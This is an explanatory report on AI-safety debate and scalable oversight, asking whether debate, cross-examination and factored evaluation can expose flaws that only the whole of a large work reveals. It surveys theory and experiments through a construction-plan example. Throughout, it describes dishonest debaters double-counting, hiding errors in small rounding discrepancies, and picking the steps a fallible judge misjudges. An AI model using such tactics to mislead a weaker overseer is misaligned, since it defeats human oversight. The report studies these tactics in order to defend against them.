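# Can debate and cross-examination expose flaws that only the whole of a large work shows?

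## What a whole-artifact flaw is and how debate is meant to expose it

In artificial intelligence research, debate is a method for judging work that the judge cannot check alone. Two debaters, who may be people or AI systems, argue opposite sides of a question in short turns, and a judge who knows less than they do, or has less time, decides who won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. The wider problem of how to give good feedback on work that the overseer could neither do nor check is called scalable oversight.

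An artifact, in this report, is a large finished work under judgment, such as a novel, a codebase, a research project or a long plan. A judge with only an afternoon cannot read one from end to end and can only sample it. Sampling may catch a flaw contained in one passage, but it misses a whole-artifact flaw, which is a defect that no single excerpt shows when read alone. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (Fukui, 2026) gives a small example from a contract in which one section caps an indemnity at 200% and a distant section exempts data breaches from any cap. Each clause is ordinary alone, but together they leave the client with a cap that does not cover data breaches.

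### A plan with 300 steps

Suppose that a contractor hands over a construction plan in 300 numbered steps. Each step gives a task, its dates, the equipment, a price and an expected duration. An engineer who reads any one step finds nothing to object to. The plan has five flaws all the same:

- Conflict between distant places: steps 12 and 241 need the same crane in the same week. Either booking would be fine without the other.
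- Total: the costs add up to more than the budget, though no price is odd.
- Rate: one duration in ten is optimistic, which makes 30 steps, although the author claims that at most 2% are, which would make 6. Finding one optimistic duration proves nothing, since the author admits to a few.
- Omission: no step anywhere provides the safety inspection. Every step is right as it stands, and the fault lies in a step that does not exist.
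- Holistic quality: the strategy is unwise. Experienced builders who took in the whole plan would advise against it, and they might struggle to say which step makes it so.

### The roles and the rival methods

The author is the debater who defends the artifact, and the opponent is the one who attacks it. The judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model, gives the verdict but cannot examine the whole artifact. The opponent's main tool is the pointer, a reference to one exact place that the judge can open and inspect. In a text, the pointer is often a verified quote, which software has checked word for word against the source. A witness is a set of pointers, or an object such as a failing test, that is enough to prove a flaw to the judge. For example, steps 12 and 241 together are a witness to the crane conflict. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*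 that a verified witness proves an answer is wrong, while the lack of one proves only that the answer survived this round of attack.

To learn whether the opponent adds anything, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues one side to the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the judge questions one consultant who argues for one of two answers. The consultant is commonly assigned the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* presents consultancy as a stand-in for the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a model's answers and nobody argues back. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal object that making a consultant defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy look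 artificially weak, so they let the consultant defend its own answer.

Factored evaluation, the other rival to debate, divides an artifact into parts, has a separate judge assess each part, and combines the verdicts. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tried it on short arguments about movie reviews. Each argument was a small tree, with a claim on top, subclaims below it and quotes at the bottom. Each participant saw one step of the tree without the others and estimated how likely the claim was, given its support. If 300 engineers each pass one step of the construction plan and their votes are combined, the plan passes unanimously, even if it has a flaw that only the whole plan shows. A judge in a debate, by contrast, usually reads the entire exchange before deciding.

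Dividing the work does help with some flaws, though. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) compares AI judges that examine an AI research assistant's work piece by piece with judges that take the whole response at once. Piecewise judging was better at catching local failures, such as missing evidence, which often get missed in a long report. Judging the whole response was better at catching failures that need context, such as drifting off topic.

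Cross-examination means questioning the author, or a saved copy of the author, and comparing the answers. It came out of work at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*, and it counters a particular trick. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, three of them between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. Challenged on the first half, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. Challenged on the second, the debater lists 5 and 7. Each answer is defensible, but the debater has counted 5 twice. An opponent with access to an earlier copy of the debater, which does not know which half is under attack, can ask it where the 5 belongs and quote the reply. Some theory papers use "cross-examination" for a different procedure, the step challenge, in which the author writes out every intermediate result and the opponent names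 one wrong step.

### What the 2018 proposal promised

In the original game, both debaters see the question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making brief statements up to a limit. The judge picks a winner under an instruction such as to favour whoever "said the most useful true thing", and one debater's gain is the other's loss. The game relies on the claim, which Irving and colleagues treat as empirical, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Where this holds, honesty should be the winning strategy.

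They illustrate the game with the choice of a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The full case for either place is a huge tree of points and counterpoints about things like beaches, temperatures and prices, and the debate follows one path through it. Because each debater picks the reply that most damages the other's case, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree, much as a single game between two strong Go players is evidence about who plays better. Irving and colleagues proved that, in an idealised mathematical model, a debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle a far larger class of questions than the judge could alone.

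They extended the game to material too big to show the judge in full. Their examples are a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, where the question is whether it supports a theory of the early universe, and a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing. The debaters know all of the material and reveal small parts to the judge as they argue. The only condition is that the revealed parts are genuine, since two people cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if neither can uncover it. This approach is attractive for the construction plan. The opponent reads all 300 steps, finds the crane conflict, and shows the judge two of the steps, and the judge reaches the same verdict as someone who read the whole plan.

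A toy experiment tested this idea with a small neural network as the judge and an image of a handwritten digit as the artifact. The judge never saw the whole image. One debater named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing inked pixels, which they could not fake. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar won if any of the nine false digits fooled the judge. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. No single pixel identifies a digit, so this is a very simple case of a few chosen excerpts conveying a property of the whole. A search program with full access to the judge chose the debaters' moves, which is close to perfect play and far from how people or language models argue.

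Lying debaters did best when they passed other digits off as an 8 or a 9. A 5 differs from an 8 mainly in the ink it lacks, and the rules let debaters uncover only ink. Irving and colleagues note that an honest debater could have refuted the lie by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke. The missing safety inspection is also an absence, and the digit result suggests that the rules about what a debater may point to determine which flaws the debater can prove.

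Irving and colleagues also imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. Bob answers that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and the dispute narrows to one inference that the judge can check by logic alone. Alice cannot switch to another lemma if she loses, because she committed to this one as the first mistake. The example shows how debate might cope with length. It is less informative about whole-artifact flaws, because an unwise strategy, unlike a false lemma, may not be located in any one place.

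### The many-pointers objection

The crane conflict is the easy case, because two pointers prove it. Most of the other flaws in the plan seem to need many pointers at once. The judge would apparently have to add up 300 prices to see that the costs exceed the budget, and check a good many durations to see that one in ten is optimistic, rather than one in fifty. The judge would have to look through all 300 steps to see that the inspection is missing. Nobody can say beforehand how many steps the judge would have to weigh together to see that the strategy is unwise. The central objection to debate as a remedy for whole-artifact flaws is that proving such a flaw may take more pointers than a limited judge can hold at once. The opponent may then know that the plan will fail and still be unable to show it.

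Irving and colleagues recognised that many judgments combine several lines of evidence, while a debate explores one. They proposed that one debater summarise the evidence and the other be free to challenge any part of the summary, so that the dispute still narrows to a single consideration. They thought this would work perfectly where a simple operation such as addition combines the considerations, but were unsure whether it gives the right result in general. Their proposal makes the budget overrun look more tractable, but not the unwise strategy, because there is no agreed rule for combining 300 steps into a judgment of whether the plan is wise.

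Debate may also work poorly for cases built from many weak hints. A debater can normally win by refuting one of the other side's arguments, which keeps debates short. But if ten faint signs together suggest that a strategy is unwise, refuting one of them should hardly matter. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only when the debater has overstated that confidence. They added that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge and that only experiments would settle whether such debates work. They also considered a debate of 100 statements before a judge who can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge can still reach the right verdict, but they suspected that real people would find the task unnatural and make more mistakes.

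### What kinds of evidence exist

Mathematical theory, controlled experiments and long-standing human practice all bear on how far the objection reaches, and each has its own blind spot. Theory can establish exactly which flaws a few pointers can prove, but the 2018 model, as its inventors concede, assumes a judge who is limited but never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power. Experiments use fallible people and AI models as judges and compare their verdicts with known answers, and the need for known answers pushes experimenters towards small artifacts. Auditors, penetration testers (hired attackers who try to break into a client's systems), examiners at oral defenses and engineers at design reviews work with full-size artifacts. They seldom learn how many flaws they missed, and they rarely repeat a review without the adversary to measure the adversary's effect.

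No published experiment appears to test debate directly on whole-artifact flaws in works as large as a book or a code repository. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv, up to October 2026, found none, though they would have missed work that appeared only elsewhere.

The debate experiments nearest in form use much smaller artifacts. In the best-known series, the judge answers questions about the content of a hidden short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, not about its defects. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge six-turn debates about four detective stories they had not read. Rhetorical tricks such as padding and jargon moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic puzzles, where the judge sees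 the whole problem and the whole answer. Debate beat consultancy for three of their five pairings of strong debater and weak judge, and made no difference for the other two. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues that success on tasks made difficult by withholding information may not carry over to problems that are hard in themselves.

Work on real repositories comes closer in size. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a system on real issues in open-source projects in which one AI agent reviewed code, a second criticised the review, and a third then edited the code. The agents cooperate, and none of them has to convince a judge who cannot open the files. One result is still relevant to debate. In a test on 100 proposed code changes, the critic tended to give way to confident replies that cited no code, and in one case this caused a real bug to be dropped from the review. When Qiu and Gill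 required objections and answers to cite code, or to admit that they could not, the match with human reviewers' comments rose from 0.457 to 0.533 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Only Fukui tests something close to this type of flaw. Fukui planted 16 contradictions between distant sections in four long documents, then compared one AI reader who had the whole text with five AI reviewers who each had fixed sections and whose findings were combined into one report. Among the nine model configurations that could find such contradictions at all, the single reader missed between 21% and 38% of them, while the divided reviewers missed between 74% and 100%. The study is a preprint by one author, and Fukui discloses a serious fault in it. The labels that assigned sections to reviewers came from an earlier project and did not match these documents. A second run with corrected labels, using one model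 and two of the documents, gave nearly the same drop, from 70 of 80 contradictions found by the single reader to 12 of 80 found by the divided reviewers. The reviewers did not know that they had colleagues, so a team that exchanged notes might do better. Fukui did not test whether a reader of the whole text could prove a contradiction to a judge who could open only a few passages.

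## Theory: which flaws can be shown with a few pointers

The many-pointers objection can be tested by measuring a flaw's witness size, the smallest number of pointers that proves the flaw to the judge. Witness size doesn't always grow with the artifact. The crane conflict takes two pointers whether the plan has 300 steps or 300,000. The objection applies to flaws whose witness size does seem to grow, such as a cost overrun that depends on every price in the plan. Theorists have shown that, for a large class of flaws, far fewer pointers are needed when the author has to answer the opponent.

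### What a witness proves, and what a missing one proves

Marro and colleagues call a field a witness-admitting domain if wrong answers in it have witnesses that a judge can verify from a local excerpt alone. Their examples of witnesses include a counterexample to a lemma, an algebraic mistake in a particular line, a failing test and an internal contradiction. They warn that some fields, such as subjective evaluation, lack this structure.

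By definition, no single excerpt shows a whole-artifact flaw, so the phrase "local excerpt" fits these flaws awkwardly. But the judge's work depends mostly on how much there is to read, and hardly at all on how far apart the passages are. Once somebody has found them, two short clauses from opposite ends of a contract are as easy to compare as two neighbouring ones. If "local" means "short", the definition covers the crane conflict.

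Because nobody in this situation can certify a whole answer, Marro and colleagues replace correctness with a weaker notion, critique-resilient correctness. An answer meets this standard if, within a fixed budget of effort, a given set of critics produces no critique that a given judge upholds. They require the judge to be sound, meaning that it never upholds an invalid witness, because otherwise an upheld witness would not prove the flaw. The result depends on the critics and the judge, so better critics may later expose a flaw in an answer that passes today.

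In an experiment by Marro and colleagues, eight language models wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answered one another's questions and attacked one another's answers. A stronger model then judged whether pairs of surviving answers to the same question could both be right. It found 160 of 3,779 pairs incompatible. If it was right, each of those pairs contained at least one wrong answer that had survived the attacks. The share judged incompatible was between 14.5% and 18.3% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, the weakest model, and at most 0.4% for pairs among the four strongest. The true number of surviving errors may be higher, because two wrong answers can agree with each other. A solution to one mathematics problem is also far shorter than a codebase, so these rates may not hold for large works.

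The opponent must also name the right flaw. Under this experiment's rules, a critic who calls a proof circular loses if the actual flaw is a missing case. By the same standard, an opponent who senses that the construction plan is bad but gives the wrong reason has proved nothing.

### Flaws that need all 300 steps

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, made the many-pointers objection precise. In their model, feature debate, the world is a long list of facts, and each debater reveals one true fact per round. The judge knows beforehand how likely every possible world is and updates correctly on whatever the debaters reveal. If the answer depends on no more facts than there are rounds, the truth wins, because the honest debater can reveal all the relevant facts without help. If it depends on even one more fact than there are rounds, the verdict can be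 as wrong as possible.

Their simplest example is a statement that is true only if every one of a set of facts holds. The honest debater has to reveal the whole set, while the liar only has to avoid helping. In another example, the question is whether an odd number of the facts have the value 1. The judge's best guess stays at 50:50 until the last fact is revealed, so revealing 99 facts out of 100 doesn't help the judge.

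The missing safety inspection has the same form as the first example. "No step provides the inspection" is a claim about each of the 300 steps, so if debaters could only show the judge individual steps, proving it would take 300 pointers.

Debaters who use language can not only reveal facts but also make claims that the other side has to answer. Kovařík and Carey expected such claims to be critical to the success of debate. They illustrate this with a judge who may inspect only one pixel of a picture. One debater says a brown patch in the middle is a dog's ear, and the other says it is the collar of a white cat. They continue until one of them contradicts an earlier commitment or says something so specific that one pixel can settle it.

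Once claims are allowed, the omission becomes one of the easiest flaws in the plan to show. The opponent can't point to a missing step, but can say, "No step provides the safety inspection." The author must then point to a step that does, and the judge only has to check that step for an inspection. If the author has no such step to point to, the opponent is right. The instructions that Marro and colleagues gave their judges include a similar, smaller example, in which a critic claims that a proof never established continuity and the answerer wins by showing that line 3 does.

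This works only if the opponent thinks of the missing item and both sides agree that the plan needs it. The author may also offer a doubtful case, such as a foreman's walk around the site in step 88, but then the dispute is still about one step and whether it counts as an inspection. If the plan spreads the inspection over forty steps, the author would need a longer reply that lists the parts, and the opponent would have to name a part that is missing.

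False alarms are another problem. Even two pointers may not end the crane dispute, since the author might answer with step 180, which hires a second crane. Kovařík and Carey describe how a dishonest debater can exploit this by revealing an apparent flaw, which forces the honest side to use a round revealing the fact that resolves it. Some apparent flaws take several rounds to explain away, and the judge may lose patience first. Marro and colleagues guarded against the crudest version of this tactic by letting a judge reject a critique for making too many claims, but no critic in their experiment made that many.

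### Shrinking a total with a step challenge

The cost overrun looks harder to show than the omission because the opponent has no single missing item to demand. Suppose the budget is $10 million, the prices add up to $10.4 million, and the author claims they add up to $9.9 million. To show the overrun with facts alone, the opponent would have to present all 300 prices.

In a step challenge, the author has to write out 299 running sums: the price of steps 1 and 2 together, then of steps 1 to 3, and so on up to step 300. If the last sum exceeds the budget, the author has conceded the flaw. If it does not, the opponent names one running sum that does not follow from the one before it. Nine bits are enough to name it, since they can distinguish 512 possibilities. The judge then checks three numbers: the previous running sum, the price the author added, and the disputed running sum.

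Suppose the author's running sum is $4,310,000 after step 140, step 141 costs $25,000, and the author writes $3,835,000 as the next sum. The judge can see that this addition comes out $500,000 too low without checking the other 298.

The author can choose where to put the false addition but cannot avoid making one. The first wrong running sum must come from a faulty addition, because the earlier sums are correct and the judge reads the price from the plan itself. The opponent can then name that addition. Refusing to write the sums out does not help the author if the rules count that as a loss. Under a rule of this kind from Marro and colleagues, a critic can win with a charge of obscurity, which means that the answer leaves out something the judge would need to check it.

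Irving and colleagues had already shown in 2018 how to settle a count, such as the number of primes below some enormous number, by repeated halving. Applied to the plan, the author would state the total for all 300 steps and the total for the first 150, which implies a total for the rest. If the overall total is false, the total for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent says which. The author then splits that half, and after nine rounds the dispute has shrunk to one price, which the judge looks up. Halving keeps every statement short but takes nine exchanges, while a step challenge needs one long statement, most of which the judge ignores, and one short reply. Halving also requires a way to describe subsets that the judge understands, which numbered steps provide but unsorted invoices would not.

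Both methods depend on exact steps. If the judge accepts discrepancies under $2,000 as rounding, the author can understate each of the 299 additions by $1,700 and hide more than $500,000 without any single addition looking bad enough to reject. Irving and colleagues describe a similar problem with simulations that involve chance. A dishonest debater who picks the random events can choose ones that are each plausible but together lead to a very improbable outcome. In a simulation of the construction work, the weather could be plausibly good at every step and the finishing date still absurd. The opponent could sometimes point to a summary measure that drifts in a way chance would not explain, but Irving and colleagues doubted that such a measure always exists. They left the design of a natural debate for random simulations as an open problem.

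A running tally could also count the optimistic durations, provided that the judge recognises an optimistic duration when shown one.

### How little of a debate the judge has to read

The running sums are a special case of a general theorem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the Debate Query Complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict for every possible input, whatever the dishonest debater says. The judge may read from the disputed material and the debate transcript, and may choose each bit based on those already read. The transcript can be any length, because only the bits the judge reads count.

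Their upper bound applies to any question that a circuit can answer. A circuit here is a network of elementary logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, and its size is the number of gates. The debate has three stages:

1. Alice, who claims that the answer is no, writes down the value of every gate in the circuit.
2. Bob, who claims that the answer is yes, names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own final gate reads "yes", he can simply point to that.
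3. The judge reads the name of the gate, the value Alice gave for it, and the values of its two inputs, and checks whether they fit together.

Naming one of *s* gates takes log₂(*s*) bits. The other three readings take one bit each, so the total is log₂(*s*) + 3. If the true answer is no, Alice can fill in every gate correctly, and Bob has no wrong gate to name. If the true answer is yes, either some gate is wrong or the final gate shows yes.

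Suppose the plan stores each price as a whole number of dollars in 24 bits, so the 300 prices take 7,200 bits. Adding one bit position takes about ten gates, so the 299 additions take about 72,000 gates. Identifying one gate takes 17 bits, and the judge reads those and the three bits to compare, 20 in all. A human judge would rather compare three whole numbers than three bits, which gives the same kind of saving.

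Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also proved a lower bound. If a judge reads *q* bits, choosing each one based on the bits already read, the possible readings form a branching tree, and the verdict can depend on at most 2 to the power *q* different places. If the correct answer depends on every one of *n* bits of input, the judge must be able to reach all of them, so *q* is at least log₂(*n*). For the 7,200 bits of prices, that is 13. The judge therefore needs to read between 13 and 20 bits to check the cost total. If the judge may pick places at random and give a wrong verdict up to a third of the time, the lower bound falls by at most three bits.

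In practice, the lower bound means that the judge reads very little but must be able to open any part of the artifact. An author who keeps one annex confidential can hide the error there.

The two bounds are close for any question that a small circuit can answer, and nobody has proved a wide gap for any specific question of practical difficulty. Proving that some explicit problem with easily checked answers needs log(*n*) + 6 bits would also prove that it needs a circuit of at least 8*n* gates. The best such lower bound so far is about 5*n* gates, and complexity theorists have long tried to improve it.

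### From the 2018 theorem to the 2026 theorem

Irving and colleagues asked which questions a debate can settle if the judge is limited to polynomial time, meaning that the judge's working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, such a judge can settle the class of questions called P. With one adviser who supplies evidence, the judge can settle NP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers are easy to check given the right evidence. If an opponent may reply to the adviser, the judge can settle questions of the form "Is there a statement to which every reply fails?" Each further exchange adds a level to this hierarchy of questions.

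If the number of exchanges may grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the questions a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if the computation took an astronomically long time. An example is which player wins a board game of limited length when both play perfectly. The proof is short because a textbook theorem puts every PSPACE question into the same form as a debate: "there is a move such that for every reply there is a move", and so on, with an easy check at the end.

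The judge in the 2018 theorem reads the whole debate, which might run to thousands of pages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that the judge can skip nearly all of it. Their main theorem is that the questions a judge can settle by reading O(log *n*) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log(*n*), are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE with the addition of an advice string, which has polynomial length and depends only on *n*, the size of the question.

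One half of the proof applies the step challenge to the judge. Reading a transcript and reaching a verdict is a computation, so Alice can write it out gate by gate and Bob can name a faulty gate. A new judge then checks only that gate. The other half starts with a judge who reads only O(log *n*) bits. The places this judge could ever look at are few enough that the debaters can leave out the rounds the judge would never read. A table on the crib sheet can list every move the judge might make. The result is a debate of modest length that is easy to judge, which the 2018 theorem already covers.

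For an input of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the lower bound on the judge's reading at around 20 queries, however hard the problem is. The upper bound depends on the size of the computation, but it grows very slowly, since squaring that size only doubles the number of bits needed to name a gate. If the circuit has a trillion gates, the step challenge takes 43 bits.

### Which versions of the objection survive

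These theorems show that a limited judge can detect some flaws that depend on every part of an artifact. For example, whether a million bits contain an odd number of ones depends on all of them. If debaters can only reveal facts, they must reveal all million bits to settle the question, but with a step challenge, about 25 bits are enough. The proofs rest on assumptions that a real artifact may not meet.

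In the 2026 model, everyone knows the circuit in advance. The parties to the construction plan agree on how to add up costs, but most judgments about large works have no such agreed procedure. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, address part of this difficulty by allowing human judgments as steps in the computation. Their motivating example is a long legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions and paying experts to read every page is too expensive. They proved that, under suitable conditions, a judge can verify a chain of such judgments by consulting people a fixed number of times, however long the chain is.

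Their work also gives a theoretical reason to have an opponent. For tasks with exact mathematical definitions, a judge can check a specially encoded solution without an opponent by reading three bits at random. The theorem behind that method fails once the computation can consult a source whose workings nobody can inspect, such as a person's opinion. Having two debaters compete makes efficient checking possible again.

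The result requires the debaters to write out their reasoning, possibly at great length, in a form that careful people could in principle check in full. It does not apply where nobody can write such an account.

The opponent must also be able to find the faulty step. The 2026 proofs give both debaters unlimited computing power. A spreadsheet is enough to find an error in a list of prices, but in a long argument the opponent may know that the conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, lets honest debaters win with about as much computing power as their rivals, under assumptions about stability.

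The simplest proofs assume a judge who never misjudges a step. The step challenge helps a fallible judge somewhat, because checking one step instead of 299 leaves only one chance to err. But a debater chooses which step is checked, so if the judge is reliable on most steps and easily confused by five, a dishonest opponent will choose one of the five. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) allow for judgments that vary at random, and they note that repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes errors rarer. Repetition helps little if the judge makes the same mistake every time. According to the 2026 paper, it is an open question whether debates between real language models need as little reading as the theorems imply.

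These results help least with the unwise strategy, though part of that flaw may be tractable. Suppose the case against the strategy consists of ten faint signs. Kovařík and Carey show that independent pieces of evidence add up when the judge expresses belief as the logarithm of the odds. If both sides agreed to give each sign a weight, the case would become a total like the cost total, and the dispute would narrow to one weight. This requires signs that are independent of one another and a judge who can say how much one of them should weigh.

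Experienced builders may have neither if the plan is unwise because of how its parts affect one another. Marro and colleagues likewise leave open whether their method works for creative writing and policy analysis. Nobody has shown whether short witnesses exist for flaws of this kind.

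## Theory: an opponent who chooses where to look, against reviewers with fixed parts

A short witness helps the judge only after somebody has found it, and the two methods search for it differently. In factored evaluation, an organiser assigns the parts to reviewers before anyone has read the whole artifact. In a debate, the opponent reads the whole artifact and then chooses what the judge should open.

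### What a fixed division misses

Suppose an organiser splits the 300 steps of the construction plan at random into 30 parts of 10 and gives each part to one reviewer. The reviewer who holds step 12 also holds nine of the other 299 steps, so the chance that they hold step 241 is 9/299, or about 3%. In the other 97% of splits, no reviewer sees both crane bookings, so even careful reading cannot reveal the conflict. If a conflict shows only when three steps are read together, the chance that one reviewer holds all three is 0.08%. The chance also falls as the artifact grows if the parts stay the same size. In a codebase of 10,000 functions split into parts of 10, two particular functions share a part 0.09% of the time.

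The organiser could tell reviewers to check every combination, but 300 steps form 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Covering the pairs takes far fewer than 44,850 reviews, because a reviewer who reads ten steps can compare 45 pairs. If the organiser cuts the plan into 60 blocks of five steps and assigns every pair of blocks to a reviewer, each pair of steps goes to at least one reviewer. That takes 1,770 reviews, and any scheme with ten steps per reviewer needs at least 997.

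| Arrangement | Reviews of ten steps | Chance that one reviewer sees both crane bookings |
|---|---|---|
| One random split | 30 | 3% |
| 23 random splits | 690 | 50% |
| 98 random splits | 2,940 | 95% |
| Every pair of five-step blocks | 1,770 | 100% |

An opponent who knows about the conflict names steps 12 and 241, and the judge reads only those two. Someone still has to find the conflict among all those pairs, but that work now falls to the opponent, who has the time and has read everything. The opponent may still miss it. In Fukui's experiment, even the AI readers who had the whole text missed some of the planted contradictions.

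### What a better division recovers

An organiser who knows what kind of flaw to expect can do much better than splitting the steps at random. If the organiser sorts them by equipment, one reviewer gets all the crane bookings and sees the clash. But each way of sorting catches one kind of conflict. If step 30 obtains a permit that forbids noise after dark and step 212 schedules drilling at night, sorting by equipment will probably separate them.

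Reviewers can also pass summaries to someone who combines them. For the cost overrun, 30 reviewers each add ten prices and one more person adds the 30 subtotals, which gives the exact total without any debate. The same arrangement can count the optimistic durations, and it can find the missing inspection, since 30 reports of "no inspection here" prove the omission. It also catches the crane conflict if every reviewer passes on a list of bookings with dates. Dividing the work finds most of the plan's flaws, provided someone has told the reviewers what to report. But a reviewer who sees one part can't tell which details matter only in combination with something elsewhere, and the method fails when a summary leaves out one of those details.

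Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI met this problem when they applied the method to whole books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, they trained versions of GPT-3, which could take in about 1,500 words at a time, to summarise books that averaged over 100,000 words. An algorithm cut each book into chunks. The model summarised every chunk, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained. People rated each summary only against the text it came directly from, so nobody had to read a whole book to give feedback. Wu and colleagues estimated that ratings from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much each.

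For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that readers sometimes gave to human-written summaries. The model's average was still well below the human average. Whole-book summaries were rated lower than any of the subtasks because mistakes in the lower-level summaries carried through to the final one.

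Wu and colleagues describe how dividing a book into parts loses information. In a mystery, an early detail may become important only much later, after the chapter summary has dropped it. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand in a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, reported a marriage proposal. To reduce such errors, they gave the model its earlier summaries as context, but this can't help with a clue whose meaning emerges later. They thought a model might learn better ways to divide a book, but doubted that this would solve everything. Many small details may together build up love or resentment between two characters, although each is too minor for a chapter summary. The ten faint signs that a building strategy is unwise would be lost in the same way.

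In 2021, books had to be divided because no version of GPT-3 could read one in a single pass. Fukui's 2026 comparison used models that could read the whole document, and dividing it still did harm. Fukui's reviewers did not pass upward summaries designed to preserve the relevant clauses, so the comparison shows the harm from crude division but not how much of the loss careful division would recover.

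### Settling a million steps in twenty rounds

An opponent can also choose where to look over several rounds, as in the repeated halving of the cost total, using each answer to decide on the next question. Computer scientists have developed this idea furthest for disputes about computation. Suppose two servers run the same program for a million steps and report different results to a client who can't afford to rerun it. Canetti and colleagues showed how the client can find out which server is right in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). The method works roughly like this:

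1. Each server gives the client a fingerprint of the machine's memory at the start and at the end. A fingerprint is a short code, and in practice nobody can construct two different memories that share one. The servers agree about the start and disagree about the end.
2. The client asks both for the fingerprint after step 500,000. If the two match, the servers parted ways in the second half. If they differ, the servers had already parted ways in the first half.
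3. The client repeats the question for the middle of whichever half remains. Since 2 to the power 20 is a little over a million, about 20 rounds leave a single step, before which the servers agree and after which they disagree.
4. The client carries out that step and sees which server is wrong.

A client who checked one step at random would have had a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the faulty one. The client also doesn't need to read all of the machine's memory, because a single step touches only a few cells. According to *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the work of checking a step grows only with the logarithm of the memory's size. The method gives the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers.

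Blockchain engineers have since used this kind of dispute in practice. Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions outside Ethereum, a public blockchain on which computation is expensive, and then posts claims about the results to Ethereum. Under the rules in Arbitrum's *BoLD*, whoever posts a claim locks up a large deposit, and the claim stands if nobody challenges it within 6.4 days. If somebody does, a program on Ethereum acts as the judge. The two sides narrow their disagreement from as many as 2²⁶ blocks of transactions to one block, then from 2¹⁹ large steps within that block to one, then from 2²³ single instructions to one. This takes at most 68 halvings for a computation of up to 2⁶⁸ instructions (about 300 billion billion). The judge then executes only that one instruction. Optimism's *Fault Dispute Game*, the rules of another such network, also narrows the dispute first to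 a block and then to an instruction.

*Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that Arbitrum's system went live on Ethereum on 12 February 2025 and estimates that about $10 billion was at stake. The paper examines an attack in which the attacker tries to keep the defender's moves, about 60 at most, off the blockchain until time runs out. The disputes replayed in Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* come from a test network, so they show that the system runs but give little evidence of how well it withstands an attacker with money to gain.

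These systems work because the computation is deterministic, so every correct run produces the same history, and because the honest side has run the whole computation, so it knows at every halving which half contains the error. The prices in the construction plan meet both conditions, but an assessment of whether the strategy is wise meets neither, since two competent builders could disagree without either making a mistake. Even for AI models, which are computer programs, the method doesn't carry over automatically. *Refereed Learning* (2025), which has two competing parties help a weak judge assess a model that the judge can only query from outside, found that the known protocols for delegated computation did not appear to apply directly.

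### Whether debate walks the same tree

One argument holds that debate can't escape the limits of factored evaluation. Both methods break a large question into a tree of smaller ones. Factored evaluation puts a reviewer at every point of the tree, while a debate follows one path from top to bottom. If a flaw can't be seen at any single point, the reviewers will miss it, and so will a debate, which covers only some of the same points.

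The literature gives this argument some support. Wu and colleagues describe their book summariser as a form of iterated amplification, a training method in which a person answers a hard question with the help of AI answers to easier ones. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, treat iterated amplification and debate as relying on the same hope, that a large argument made of steps people can understand supports the right answer. The formal model of Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explicitly makes a related assumption, that all parties agree at the outset on a simple rule for combining answers about the parts, and that this rule gives the right answer about the whole whenever those answers are right. Nobody has such a rule for judging the resentment that builds up over 400 pages.

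Defenders of debate can reply that the book summariser's tree consisted of page ranges, which an algorithm fixed before anyone read the book, while a debate's tree consists of claims, which the debaters choose after reading everything. An opponent can make the claim "Steps 12 and 241 need the same crane", but a tree of ten-step parts will contain it only if the two steps happen to fall in the same part.

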